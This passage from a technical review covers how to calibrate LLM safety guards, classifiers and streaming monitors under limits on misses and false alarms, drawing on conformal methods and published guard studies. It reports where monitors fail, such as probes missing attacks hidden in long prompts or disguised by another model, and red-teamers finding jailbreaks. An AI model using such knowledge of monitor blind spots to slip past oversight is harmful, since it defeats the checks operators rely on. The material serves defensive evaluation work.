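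Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a way to choose among such candidates while keeping an error limit. For a limit on misses, it works as follows:

1. List the candidate filters before looking at the calibration set.
2. For each candidate, take as the null hypothesis that its true miss rate is above the limit α.
3. Test every candidate on the calibration set, strictly enough that the chance of approving even one bad candidate is at most δ.
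4. Among the approved candidates, choose whichever is best by some other measure, such as the share of harmless text it passes.

Step 4 can safely select the best performer because the guarantee in step 3 covers the whole approved list. With probability at least 1 − δ, no filter on the list breaks the limit, so the operator can choose from it in any way, even by using the same data again. Without such a guarantee, selecting the best performer is usually risky, because its result may be due to chance.

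The simplest way to make step 3 strict enough is the Bonferroni correction, which means testing each of N candidates at level δ/N. Suppose an operator wants a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, and will approve only a prompt that catches every attack in the calibration set. For a single prompt, 299 attacks are enough. If the operator tries ten prompts with miss rates above 1% on them, each has up to a 5% chance of a perfect result, and the chance that at least one is approved could approach 50%. The correction lowers the maximum chance for each prompt to 0.5%, which requires 528 attacks. For a hundred prompts, the number is 757. Each tenfold increase in candidates requires 229 more attacks.

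An operator who does have a score can avoid needing the extra data. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend testing thresholds in order, starting with the one most likely to meet the limit and stopping at the first failure. This needs no correction because a bad threshold can be approved only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. With an exact binomial test, this procedure allows the same number of calibration errors as the umbrella algorithm. Prompts have no natural order, so trying many of them takes more data.

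The same framework can limit misses and false alarms together. The null hypothesis becomes that a candidate breaks at least one of the limits, and its p-value is the larger of the two separate p-values. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this to an image classifier, limiting wrongly rejected pictures to 5% and wrong predictions on the remaining pictures to 1%. The system still rejected more than 99% of pictures from an unrelated collection. Limits this tight are of no use with a weaker detector. On the bell curves, no threshold keeps both error rates below 16%, so the procedure would approve nothing.

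### Limiting missed attacks

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* applies this framework to system prompts. Its method limits missed attacks and then passes as much harmless text as possible, on the grounds that a miss can expose the system to an attack while a false alarm mainly makes it less useful.

To decide whether a prompt meets the limit, the method calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound. If a prompt misses k of m attacks, the bound is the miss rate r at which so few misses would have only a small probability β:

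Σ C(m, j) r^j (1 − r)^(m − j) = β, summed from j = 0 to k

When there are no misses, the bound simplifies to r = 1 − β^(1/m). The method certifies the prompt if the bound is at or below the limit.

The paper's first procedure, CPS, uses a prompt-writing program to produce 20 prompts from different samples of the training data, then tests them all on separate certification data. A Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of prompts, so β is 0.5% when δ is 10%. When attacks are scarce, a prompt's observed miss rate must be well below the limit for it to qualify. One dataset has only 149 certification attacks, so a prompt can miss at most five of them (3.4%) to qualify for a 10% limit.

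CPS fails if none of the 20 prompts qualifies. The second procedure, CRISP, keeps writing new ones. In each round it rewrites the best certified prompt to pass more harmless text, and the most promising uncertified prompt to catch more attacks. If the program that does the rewriting could study the certification attacks, its prompts might fit those attacks and nothing else. It therefore sees only mistakes on training examples, and CRISP restricts what the search can learn from the certification set:

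1. It calculates an upper bound on the prompt's miss rate from the training attacks. If that is above the limit, it rejects the prompt without consulting the certification set.
2. Otherwise it calculates a bound from the certification attacks. If this is lower than the training bound, it reveals only that the training bound was cautious enough.
3. If it is not lower, CRISP releases a rounded figure from the certification set and counts a failure.

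Later tests become stricter with every check and every failure, and the search stops when another answer could break the guarantee.

The experiments used four datasets. Two cover prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model will read. These instructions appear in outside documents in BIPIA and in the user's message in Deepset. In the other two datasets, the guard checks outputs, looking for replies that leak a confidential system prompt in one and private information in the other. The table gives test results with the small OpenAI model gpt-5.4-mini as the guard.

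| Dataset | Limit on misses | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless text blocked | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless text blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 10% | none certified | none certified | 1% | 22% |
| BIPIA | 20% | none certified | none certified | 14% | 15% |
| BIPIA | 30% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 11% |
| Deepset | 10% | none certified | none certified | 4% | 6% |
| Deepset | 20% | 9% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
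| Deepset | 30% | 15% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Leaked system prompts | 30% | 21% | 22% | 8% | 40% |
| Private information | 30% | 15% | 3% | 22% | 4% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit. CRISP's main advantage is that it nearly always finds a prompt to certify, but its prompts are not always better. With the older gpt-4o-mini as the guard and a 10% limit on missed attacks on BIPIA, the CPS prompt missed 6% of attacks and blocked 16% of harmless text. CRISP's prompt missed only 2% of attacks but blocked 42% of harmless text, because it was stricter than the limit required.

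The same thing happened when the researchers re-split the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each split. With a 20% limit, it certified a prompt in 49 of the splits, and all 49 met the limit on test data, although the guarantee is only for 90%. The average miss rate was 9%, less than half the limit. An operator willing to accept 20% therefore gets a stricter filter than necessary.

The method applies directly to outputs, because the mathematics doesn't depend on whether a user or a chatbot wrote the text. In practice, though, it is hard to find enough unsafe outputs. The dataset of leaked system prompts has 140 for certification, so with 20 candidates even a flawless prompt could not be certified at a limit below 3.7%. Ordinary prompt optimisation, which ignores the limit, also did well on the two output tasks. One such method, MIPROv2, missed 6% of the leaks and blocked 35% of harmless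 replies, beating CRISP on both measures. It also matched or beat both procedures on private information. Certification added a guarantee there but did not produce a better filter. An operator could get a guarantee for the MIPROv2 prompt by putting it through the same test.

### Limiting refusals in ordinary chats

Anthropic starts by limiting the other error, false alarms. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe filters that stop the company's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To compare filters fairly, they used the Neyman-Pearson approach, setting each filter to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and then measuring how well it withstood attack.

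One study compared an older system, which judged prompts and answers separately, with a newer filter that reads each answer together with its prompt. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the newer one in 226,000. The newer system's rate per attempt was about half the older one's, but the counts are so small that a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if both systems were equally easy to break.

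Although both systems were set to the same rate on WildChat, the older one refused 0.073% of real traffic and the newer one 0.038%. The lower rate strengthens the case for the newer system, which did at least as well against attackers. A single rate can also hide differences between groups of users. For example, one of the detectors set to 0.1% flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others did.

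A later version has two stages, and the team chose a different error to limit in each. The first classifier uses little compute and checks everything, while a more accurate second one checks only what the first has flagged. They set the second stage to the usual 0.1%, but set the first to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in earlier tests. As a result, about 10% of traffic reaches the second stage.

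This arrangement makes sense because the system refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time, but the second stage can correct it, whereas nothing later corrects a miss. The two-stage system used less than a fifth as much computing as the single filter, and attackers found weaknesses at about the same rate. An operator with several layers can therefore limit, at each layer, the error that later layers can't correct, rather than limiting the same error at all of them.

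### Weighting several error rates

Google DeepMind did not fix a limit on either error for the probes described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). These probes are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They classify users' prompts, but the same method could set a threshold for outputs.

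The researchers report nine error rates for each probe. Four are false-alarm rates, covering ordinary requests, very long ones, and harmless questions about cybersecurity that resemble attacks. Five are miss rates for different kinds of attack. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average, in which a false-alarm rate on ordinary requests has weight 50, a miss rate 5, and a false-alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. Only two of the nine rates were available when they set thresholds, which leaves

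loss = (50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary requests + 5 × miss rate on short attacks) / 55

The weights seem to make a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss, but they apply to rates, and attacks are rare. In terms of individual cases, the price of a miss is

λ = (5 / 50) × (1 − π) / π

This weighting makes a miss about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if one request in a thousand is an attack, but only about 10 times as bad if one in a hundred is. The relative harm implied by the weights therefore depends on how common attacks are, and someone who reads the weights themselves as measures of harm could wrongly conclude that a false alarm is worse than a miss.

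Kramár and colleagues disclose that they raised the weight on misses from 1 to 5 after seeing results, because the original weight gave few false alarms but extremely high miss rates. For the probe design they selected, false alarms on ordinary requests rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, while misses fell from 17% to 9% on short attacks and from 70% to 42% on attacks that another model had disguised. They also tried hard cut-offs for false-alarm rates but found the resulting jumps too confusing. With a cut-off of 0.5%, for example, a probe at 0.49% passes and a practically identical one at 0.51% fails. Such jumps matter to a team ranking hundreds of trained probes, but much less to an operator setting one threshold.

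In an average, a good result on one error rate can hide a very bad one on another. Under the original weights, one probe had the same overall test error, 0.94%, as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much more expensive to use as a guard. But the probe missed 92% of attacks placed in very long prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13%. A separate limit on each miss rate would have ruled out the probe.

The team came close to using separate limits in an automated search for new probe designs. It multiplied each error rate by a weight and used the largest product as the design's score. The weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 40 for those on long prompts, 6.7 for those on harmless cybersecurity questions, and 4 for misses. A design can score 0.4 or lower only if these rates are at most 0.2%, 1%, 6% and 10%. Minimising the score amounts to tightening all four limits together, so a low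 rate for one kind of error cannot make up for a high rate for another.

### Whether a limit is less arbitrary than a cost

Supporters of error limits say that people can agree on a limit more easily than on the relative harm of two mistakes. A sceptic can reply that somebody still has to pick the number. The limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on missed attacks, and the 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, don't follow from any estimate of harm. An earlier system was hard to deploy because of its computing requirements and because it refused 0.38% of real traffic. This gives Cunningham and colleagues a practical reason to want a low refusal rate, but not a reason to choose 0.1% over 0.2%.

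On the bell curves, tightening the false-alarm limit from 1% to 0.1% cuts the detection rate from 37% to 14%. An operator who picks 0.1% because it is a round number therefore lets through more than 60% of the unsafe outputs that the 1% limit would have caught.

The sceptic is therefore right that a limit on one error is no better founded than a judgement of how bad each error is. The advantage of a limit is that other people can check whether the operator has kept to it. If a company announces that its filter refuses at most one harmless request in a thousand, an outsider with access to the records can check this. The company could also announce that it regards a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but no record of the filter's behaviour could show that judgement to be false. An auditor could at most check whether the threshold follows from the judgement, and would need to know the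 prevalence to do so.

This advantage is much greater for false alarms than for misses. Wrongly flagged outputs are a subset of all flagged outputs, so their share of traffic can't exceed the overall flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. As long as unsafe requests are rare, the false-alarm rate can't be noticeably higher than that, and nobody has to label any conversations to establish this.

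Misses leave no such trace. An auditor would have to look for unsafe outputs in everything the chatbot wrote, and at a prevalence of 0.1% would have to read about 299,000 outputs to collect 299 unsafe ones. The auditor could instead use a prepared set of attacks, but the measured miss rate would then depend on the set. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2% of attacks that used previously known tricks and 42% of the disguised ones. A public limit on misses therefore means little unless the company names the attacks it covers. Auditors can check a company's promise about convenience more easily than its promise about safety, which depends on a test set that the company usually chooses itself.

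### Demanding no misses at all

An operator might try to avoid choosing an error limit by requiring the filter to catch every unsafe output. Kezins and colleagues took this approach with their "pessimistic" threshold. They trained three guards to recognise toxic text, tested each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and set the threshold at the lowest score that any harmful example received.

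| Guard built on | Misses at the Youden threshold | False alarms at the Youden threshold | False alarms with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14% | 6% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 15% | 25% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 3% | 3% |

For the guard built on BERT, a small older language model, catching the last 14 harmful examples meant flagging 53 more harmless ones. The Llama guard separated harmful from harmless examples so well that the two thresholds were the same. Requiring a guard to catch every harmful example is practical only when it separates the two groups that well.

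Even then, the filter has caught only the harmful examples in the test set. By the same calculation that gave the minimum calibration sets, a filter that misses none of 100 harmful examples could still have a miss rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. Kezins and colleagues had 10,000 harmful examples, and each guard scored some of them far below the threshold. The Llama guard's lowest score was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80.

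More data doesn't help an operator who wants to catch every unsafe output either, because a larger test set can only lower the threshold further. On the bell curves, a threshold at the lowest of 100 unsafe scores typically flags about 69% of safe outputs. With 10,000 unsafe examples, it flags about 97%. An operator who instead limits misses to 3% needs nearly the same threshold with 100 examples, because 95% confidence in meeting that limit requires no misses in the test set. With 10,000 examples, the operator can allow 271 misses, and the share of safe outputs flagged falls to about 47%.

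## Whether accurate classifiers still work under a strict false-alarm limit

An operator who limits false alarms to 1% of safe outputs uses only the far left of a guard model's ROC curve. Developers usually compare guard models by accuracy, F1 or the area under the curve, and none of these shows how a model performs in that region. The guard model that scores best on these metrics may catch fewer unsafe outputs than others under the limit.

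### Two curves that cross

When most outputs are safe, a classifier can miss many unsafe ones and still have high accuracy because it correctly passes the safe ones, as *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out. F1 leaves out these correct passes, but like accuracy, it describes a single threshold, often the default of 0.5, and guards with nearly the same F1 can make different mistakes. *Exstill* (2026), for example, reports a company's tests of its own guard, Polyglot-DC2-Guard. The guard's F1 was within one point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's on each of four averages, but its false-alarm rate on one measure was 9.8%, less than half of Qwen3Guard's.

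The area under the ROC curve, which covers every threshold, equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe output scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. But the thresholds that meet a 1% false-alarm limit take up only the leftmost hundredth of the plot, so a detector that caught no unsafe outputs at those thresholds could still have an area as high as 0.99.

Two invented detectors show how misleading this can be. Detector A produces the two bell curves from the earlier sections, with safe scores centred at 0, unsafe scores centred at 2, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. Detector B gives safe outputs the same scores as A, but its unsafe scores are centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 3. B therefore gives many unsafe outputs very high scores, but it also scores 16% of unsafe outputs below the average safe output.

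| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Best accuracy, half the outputs unsafe | 84% | 81% |
| Best F1, half the outputs unsafe | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Detection rate at 20% false alarms | 88% | 76% |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 64% | 67% |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 37% | 59% |

The two curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 7%. A does better on all three averages, but an operator with a 1% limit would catch far more unsafe outputs with B.

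A larger area under the ROC curve means a better test only if the tests' curves don't cross, according to *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020). *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) gives an example of such crossing, and reports that antivirus vendors prefer to measure the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. The partial area is a compromise that averages the detection rate over a chosen range of false-alarm rates. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) shows how to train a detector to maximise it.

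### Small differences in area, large differences in detection

Even when curves don't cross, the area can make detectors look more alike than they are. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested several detectors, both published guards and probes that read a language model's internal activity, on 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts. The last column of the table gives the detection rate that two equally wide bell curves would produce for the same area.

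| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Equal bell curves with that area |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% | 89% |
| Best new probe, average over 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% | 74% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% | 55% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% | 44% |

ShieldGemma ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 94% of the time, yet it misses 70% of harmful prompts at the 1% false-alarm limit. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the area under the ROC curve alone is the wrong summary for safety detectors. That is fair, but ranking these five detectors by area puts them in the right order, so a developer who chose by area would have picked the best one. The last column shows that most of the gaps are about what one should expect. It would still be a mistake to assume that a detector with an area of 0.94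 is nearly as good as one with an area of 0.99.

The detection rates are also uncertain. A 1% false-alarm limit allows only seven or eight false alarms among the 750 harmless prompts, so a few difficult ones determine each threshold. And all the prompts were single, cleanly written English messages, which are probably easier to classify than real traffic.

### When a guard reasons before its verdict

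Many recent guards write out their reasoning before they label a text. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps at low false-alarm rates. They ran 11 models with and without reasoning: five standard language models, three built to reason at length, and three fine-tuned (trained further) for one of the tasks.

One task was to label a prompt or a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe, using nine test sets. The other was to decide whether the supplied documents supported an answer, using the six datasets in the HaluBench benchmark. An unsupported answer counted as a hallucination.

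The researchers took the score from the probabilities of the label tokens, as with Llama Guard in the first section. When reasoning was on, they read these probabilities after the model had finished reasoning. They measured accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5, then tightened the threshold on each dataset until the false-alarm rate was at most 1%, 3% or 5%. Because they set these thresholds on the test data, an operator who needs a safety margin would detect somewhat less unsafe content.

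The table shows two of the fine-tuned models. The safety classifier is a version of Llama-3-8B, and Lynx-8B detects hallucinations.

| | Safety, with reasoning | Safety, without | Lynx-8B, with reasoning | Lynx-8B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
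| Detection at 3% false alarms | 32.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Detection at 5% false alarms | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

At the default threshold, the safety classifier with reasoning detected 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it detected only 13.8% of unsafe texts, about a third as many as it detected without reasoning. At a 0.1% limit, the level Anthropic chose for its filters, it detected 3.7% with reasoning and 19.8% without.

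A developer choosing between versions of the safety classifier by accuracy would have picked the wrong one, but choosing by area under the ROC curve would have avoided the mistake. The version without reasoning ranks texts better, so at least part of its lower accuracy probably comes from a default threshold that doesn't suit its scores. For Lynx-8B, the ROC curves with and without reasoning cross. Reasoning gives it higher accuracy, a larger area and a higher detection rate at 5% false alarms, but at 1% it detects more hallucinations without reasoning.

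Averaged across datasets, reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task but lowered detection at the 1% false-alarm limit in all 19. The loss ranged from about 1 to 26 percentage points and was largest for the fine-tuned safety classifier. On some individual datasets, reasoning raised detection. On questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B detected 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its false-alarm rate on these questions was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so the threshold needed little tightening to meet the limit.

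### Confident mistakes

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to how reasoning changes the safety classifier's scores. Without reasoning, the classifier often gives a text a probability of being unsafe between 0.3 and 0.7. With reasoning, most scores are below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the verdict is right or wrong. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token and asked for a verdict. For one harmless prompt, the probability rose from 0.09 at the start of the reasoning to 0.99 at the end. Averaged over many false alarms, it rose steadily as the reasoning went on. A plausible explanation is that the label simply matches the conclusion already reached in the reasoning.

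In one test with Llama-8B, reasoning removed 705 of 1,095 false alarms at the default threshold and created 63 new ones. To meet a strict limit, the operator must still remove most of the remaining false alarms by raising the threshold, which works only if those false alarms score lower than the genuine detections.

A rough calculation shows that scores above 0.5 do little to separate unsafe texts from safe ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 15.3% to 1% means eliminating all but about one in fifteen false alarms. If these scores contained no information about which texts were unsafe, the detection rate would shrink in the same proportion, from 76.9% to about 5%. The actual detection rate at the 1% limit is 13.8%, which is better than that but far below the 40.0% available without reasoning.

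Overconfidence alone does no harm under a false-alarm limit, because the operator can move the threshold as long as the scores keep the texts in the same order. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, therefore attributes a similar gap between two guards to how they rank texts. LeanGuard, a small model that produces only a label, has an average F1 of 82.9, and GuardReasoner-1B, which reasons first, has 82.1. At a 1% false-alarm rate, LeanGuard detects 44.8% of harmful texts and GuardReasoner-1B detects 10.1%. The two guards have different architectures, however, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Chegini and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence because they switched reasoning on and off in each model.

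A guard's scores can be so concentrated at the extremes that they barely rank texts. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning guard that reads both images and text were at zero or one. No threshold can separate texts that share a score of one. At a 1% false-alarm limit, the guard kept only about a tenth of the detection rate it had otherwise. Na's alternative, ResponseGuard, reads the whole exchange once and gives a probability without reasoning. Its F1 on responses is slightly higher, at 77.3 against 76.6, and its calibration error is only 4.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't report how much ResponseGuard detects at a 1% false-alarm limit, and neither figure measures this. Good calibration doesn't guarantee high detection at that limit, because a well-calibrated guard can still rank too many safe texts near the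 top.

Chegini and colleagues suggest giving equal weight to the scores with and without reasoning and averaging them. On the COVID-19 questions, this raised QwQ-32B's detection rate at the 1% false-alarm limit to 79.2%, above either mode alone. On the safety datasets, the average was usually about as good as the better mode on both accuracy and detection under the strict limit, but Qwen-32B detected 33.0% with combined scores and 36.1% without reasoning. Averaging still requires the full reasoning run, so it saves no computing time.

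An easier remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. For QwQ-32B with reasoning, this raised detection on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at the 1% false-alarm limit, though detection was still better without reasoning.

### Scores with only a few levels

An operator who can't see token probabilities may ask the model to state its confidence as a number. For QwQ-32B without reasoning, Chegini and colleagues found that using stated confidence instead of token probabilities cut average detection at a 1% false-alarm limit from 30.6% to 10.0%, and to zero on several datasets. The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly overall, but models tend to give the same few numbers repeatedly, and a threshold can't separate texts with the same score.

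*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) also found that stated scores rank cases well but typically take about six distinct values, with more than half of all cases sharing a single value. Asking for a number between 0 and 100 doesn't solve this. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) found that when language models rated candidate training data on that scale, it was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels.

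In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) examine classifiers under a 1% false-alarm limit. Their task is to flag unwanted email, of which 29% is phishing and the rest spam. This is only an analogue of output safety, but the problem of setting a threshold is the same. They fine-tuned BERT on 26,202 emails. They also asked two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that each email was phishing.

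The researchers chose an ordinary threshold on a validation set containing 1,705 legitimate emails. They also used 2,000 other legitimate emails to compute conformal p-values, which rank a new example's score among the scores of known safe examples. They then tested both methods on 7,991 unused emails from the same collections.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false alarms | Ordinary threshold: detection | Conformal threshold: false alarms | Conformal threshold: detection |
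|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, single fixed run | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, average of three varied runs | 105 | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

BERT, with its many distinct scores, met the limit with an ordinary threshold, but Claude and GPT-4o met it only with the conformal threshold. The researchers also tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities. Neither changed any results for the two general-purpose models. Both methods keep the emails in the same order and give emails with equal scores equal probabilities, so the threshold still fell between the same two of Claude's 11 scores.

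The overshoot with Claude more likely comes from the treatment of tied scores than from an unlucky validation set, because it is too large to blame on bad luck. If the true false-alarm rate at the ordinary threshold is near 4%, about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails should have reached it, but a 1% limit allows only 17. A procedure that finds the score at the 99th percentile and flags everything at or above it will flag every email with that score. Conformal p-values count ties against flagging, so they exclude those emails. An ordinary threshold that excluded them would probably have met the limit too. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that conformal calibration doesn't improve the ranking, and that a raw threshold chosen with knowledge of the test labels could match its results.

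GPT-4o's low detection rate also comes from tied scores. Its available thresholds jump from a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to 1.5%, so an operator who sets a 1% limit has to use the stricter threshold and misses almost a third of the unwanted emails. The operator would use the same threshold under a 0.1% limit.

### Finer scores

Averaging several answers breaks up the ties. With GPT-4o set to vary its answers, the average of three runs had 105 distinct values and detected 73.2% of unwanted emails under the conformal threshold, compared with 56.4% for the fixed run. But more distinct values don't always improve detection. A single varied run had 33, three times as many as the fixed run, but detected only 28.5%. The extra values help only if they separate unwanted emails from legitimate ones, and much of the variation in a single run is noise.

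If token probabilities are available, one run can be enough to get a finer score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) weights each possible score by the probability that the model assigns to it, so a model that splits its probability between 4 and 5 gives a score such as 4.6 instead of 5. In one example, a judge using whole numbers from 1 to 5 compared a correct and an incorrect attempt at a task 100 times and tied them 88 times. Weighted scores eliminated the ties and put the correct attempt ahead 69 times. A 20-point scale raised that to 77.

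Another option is to break ties at random, as the Neyman-Pearson lemma requires when many outputs share a score. In Bista and colleagues' test, this raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 80.0%, with 1.1% false alarms, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number. A user could get a blocked harmless message through by sending it again, and an attacker could do the same with a harmful one.

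### What the reviewers would see

About half the test emails were unwanted, far more than in most inboxes, so Bista and colleagues also calculated the workload for BERT if only 2% were. At that rate, the conformal threshold reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, a reduction of 25 (95% interval 10 to 43). Precision rose from 71% to 78%, and the detection rate hardly changed. The ordinary threshold already met the 1% limit, so this gain comes from applying a slightly stricter threshold to an excellent score, and any method could have produced that threshold.

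Under the same limit, the same calculation gives very different results for the other two models, Claude and GPT-4o. Among 10,000 emails with 200 unwanted ones, Claude's conformal threshold avoids about 310 false alarms and misses 12 or 13 more unwanted emails than the ordinary threshold. That is about 25 false alarms avoided for each extra miss, which many operators would accept. GPT-4o's conformal threshold avoids about 140 false alarms and misses 65 more unwanted emails, so it avoids only about two false alarms for each extra miss. Few operators would accept that, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject the fixed GPT-4o scores for a 1% limit.

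All the detection rates may be too high. A simple text classifier could identify which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time, so the three models may have relied partly on the style of a collection rather than on signs of spam. This affects the comparison between thresholds less, because every method used the same scores.

### Choosing a detector at the threshold in use

Supporters of error limits see the reasoning guards and the fixed GPT-4o run as real examples of a limit that can't make up for a poor score. Bista and colleagues recommend that an operator decide in advance on the lowest acceptable detection rate and reject any guard that falls below it.

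Replacing the false-alarm limit with the goal of minimising total harm doesn't avoid the problem. When unsafe outputs are rare, the threshold that does the least harm often has a low false-alarm rate too. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million outputs are unsafe and a miss is as bad as 70 false alarms. At its best threshold, detector A does as much harm as 53,900 false alarms. Detector B, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, does as much harm as about 35,700. A developer who chose the detector with the higher accuracy, F1 or area would pick A, which does about 50% more harm.

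Both sides therefore need to know guards' detection rates at low false-alarm rates, and measuring these takes many safe examples. Llorente-Saguer used 750 harmless prompts, so a 0.1% limit would allow no false alarms, and each guard's ranking would depend on its single highest-scoring harmless prompt.

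## Whether the limit holds when an output is checked repeatedly

A guard that judges each text once has one chance to raise a false alarm. A monitor that checks an answer while the chatbot writes it may do so dozens of times, and any check can stop the answer. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a safe answer passes 20 checks with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the monitor wrongly flags about 18% of safe answers.

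### What the limit should cover

Successive checks of one answer are rarely independent, because each covers mostly the same text as the one before. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator who knows nothing about this dependence can say only that the overall rate lies between the rate for one check and that rate times the number of checks. For 20 checks at 1% each, the range is 1% to 20%. If the scores follow bell curves and any two checks have a correlation of 0.5, the overall rate is about 10%.

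One remedy is to cut the limit for each check to 0.05%. Over 20 checks these limits add up to 1%, so the overall limit holds even if the results of the checks depend on one another. But the operator has to know the maximum number of checks in advance, and a 0.05% limit needs at least 5,990 independent calibration examples for 95% confidence, compared with 299 for a 1% limit.

It is simpler to define the false-alarm rate over the whole output, as Schirmer and colleagues do:

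false-alarm rate = P(at least one check scores above the threshold, given that the output is safe)

The same definition works for a conversation or for a task that an AI agent may retry, but the choice of unit matters. If a monitor wrongly interrupts 1% of safe conversations, a person who has 50 safe conversations a month has about a 39% chance of being wrongly interrupted at least once, assuming the errors are independent. Gao argues that operators should state the unit before they calibrate the monitor.

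The choice of unit also determines how much calibration data an operator has. In one of Gao's tests, an agent operated customer-management software, and the test runs alone contained 2,237 steps. But the successful calibration runs came from only 23 independent task templates, and a 10% limit needs 29, so no threshold qualified. In another test, the unit was a set of ten attempts at the same task. One monitor had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 on single attempts. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of these sets, however, it detected none of the 38 sets that contained an unsafe attempt.

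A limit on the false alarm rate for whole outputs still applies only to the average over short and long ones, so the rate for long outputs can exceed it. Suppose half of all safe outputs get 5 checks and half get 35, and each check has the same small, independent chance of a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs overall, it flags about 0.25% of the short ones and 1.75% of the long ones.

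### One threshold for the highest score

The simplest monitor uses the same threshold at every check and raises an alarm the first time a score exceeds it. A safe output causes a false alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold. The operator can therefore take the highest score from each safe calibration sequence and set the threshold as if the monitor checked each output only once.

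Schirmer and colleagues test two ways of doing this. The first is conformal risk control, which comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It takes the lowest threshold t that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(t) is the share of the n safe calibration sequences whose highest score is above t. The extra 1/(n + 1) treats the next output as if it were certain to cause a false alarm. For false alarms, this is the same rule as flagging outputs with a conformal p-value of at most α, applied here to the highest scores. With 1,000 calibration sequences and a 1% limit, it therefore tolerates nine false alarms, and its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

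Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the limit on average loss holds for any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. In one of their tests, the loss was the share of a tumour's pixels that an image model missed. With a 10% limit and 1,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%. A monitor's operator could similarly limit the average share of a safe answer that a false alarm withholds, because a higher threshold never makes the alarm come earlier. The method can't be applied directly to the total loss from misses and false alarms, which may rise or fall as the threshold moves. For such losses, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true average can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

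The second way gives a high-probability guarantee. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, calculate an upper confidence bound U(t), which is at or above the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, and take the lowest threshold for which

U(t) ≤ α

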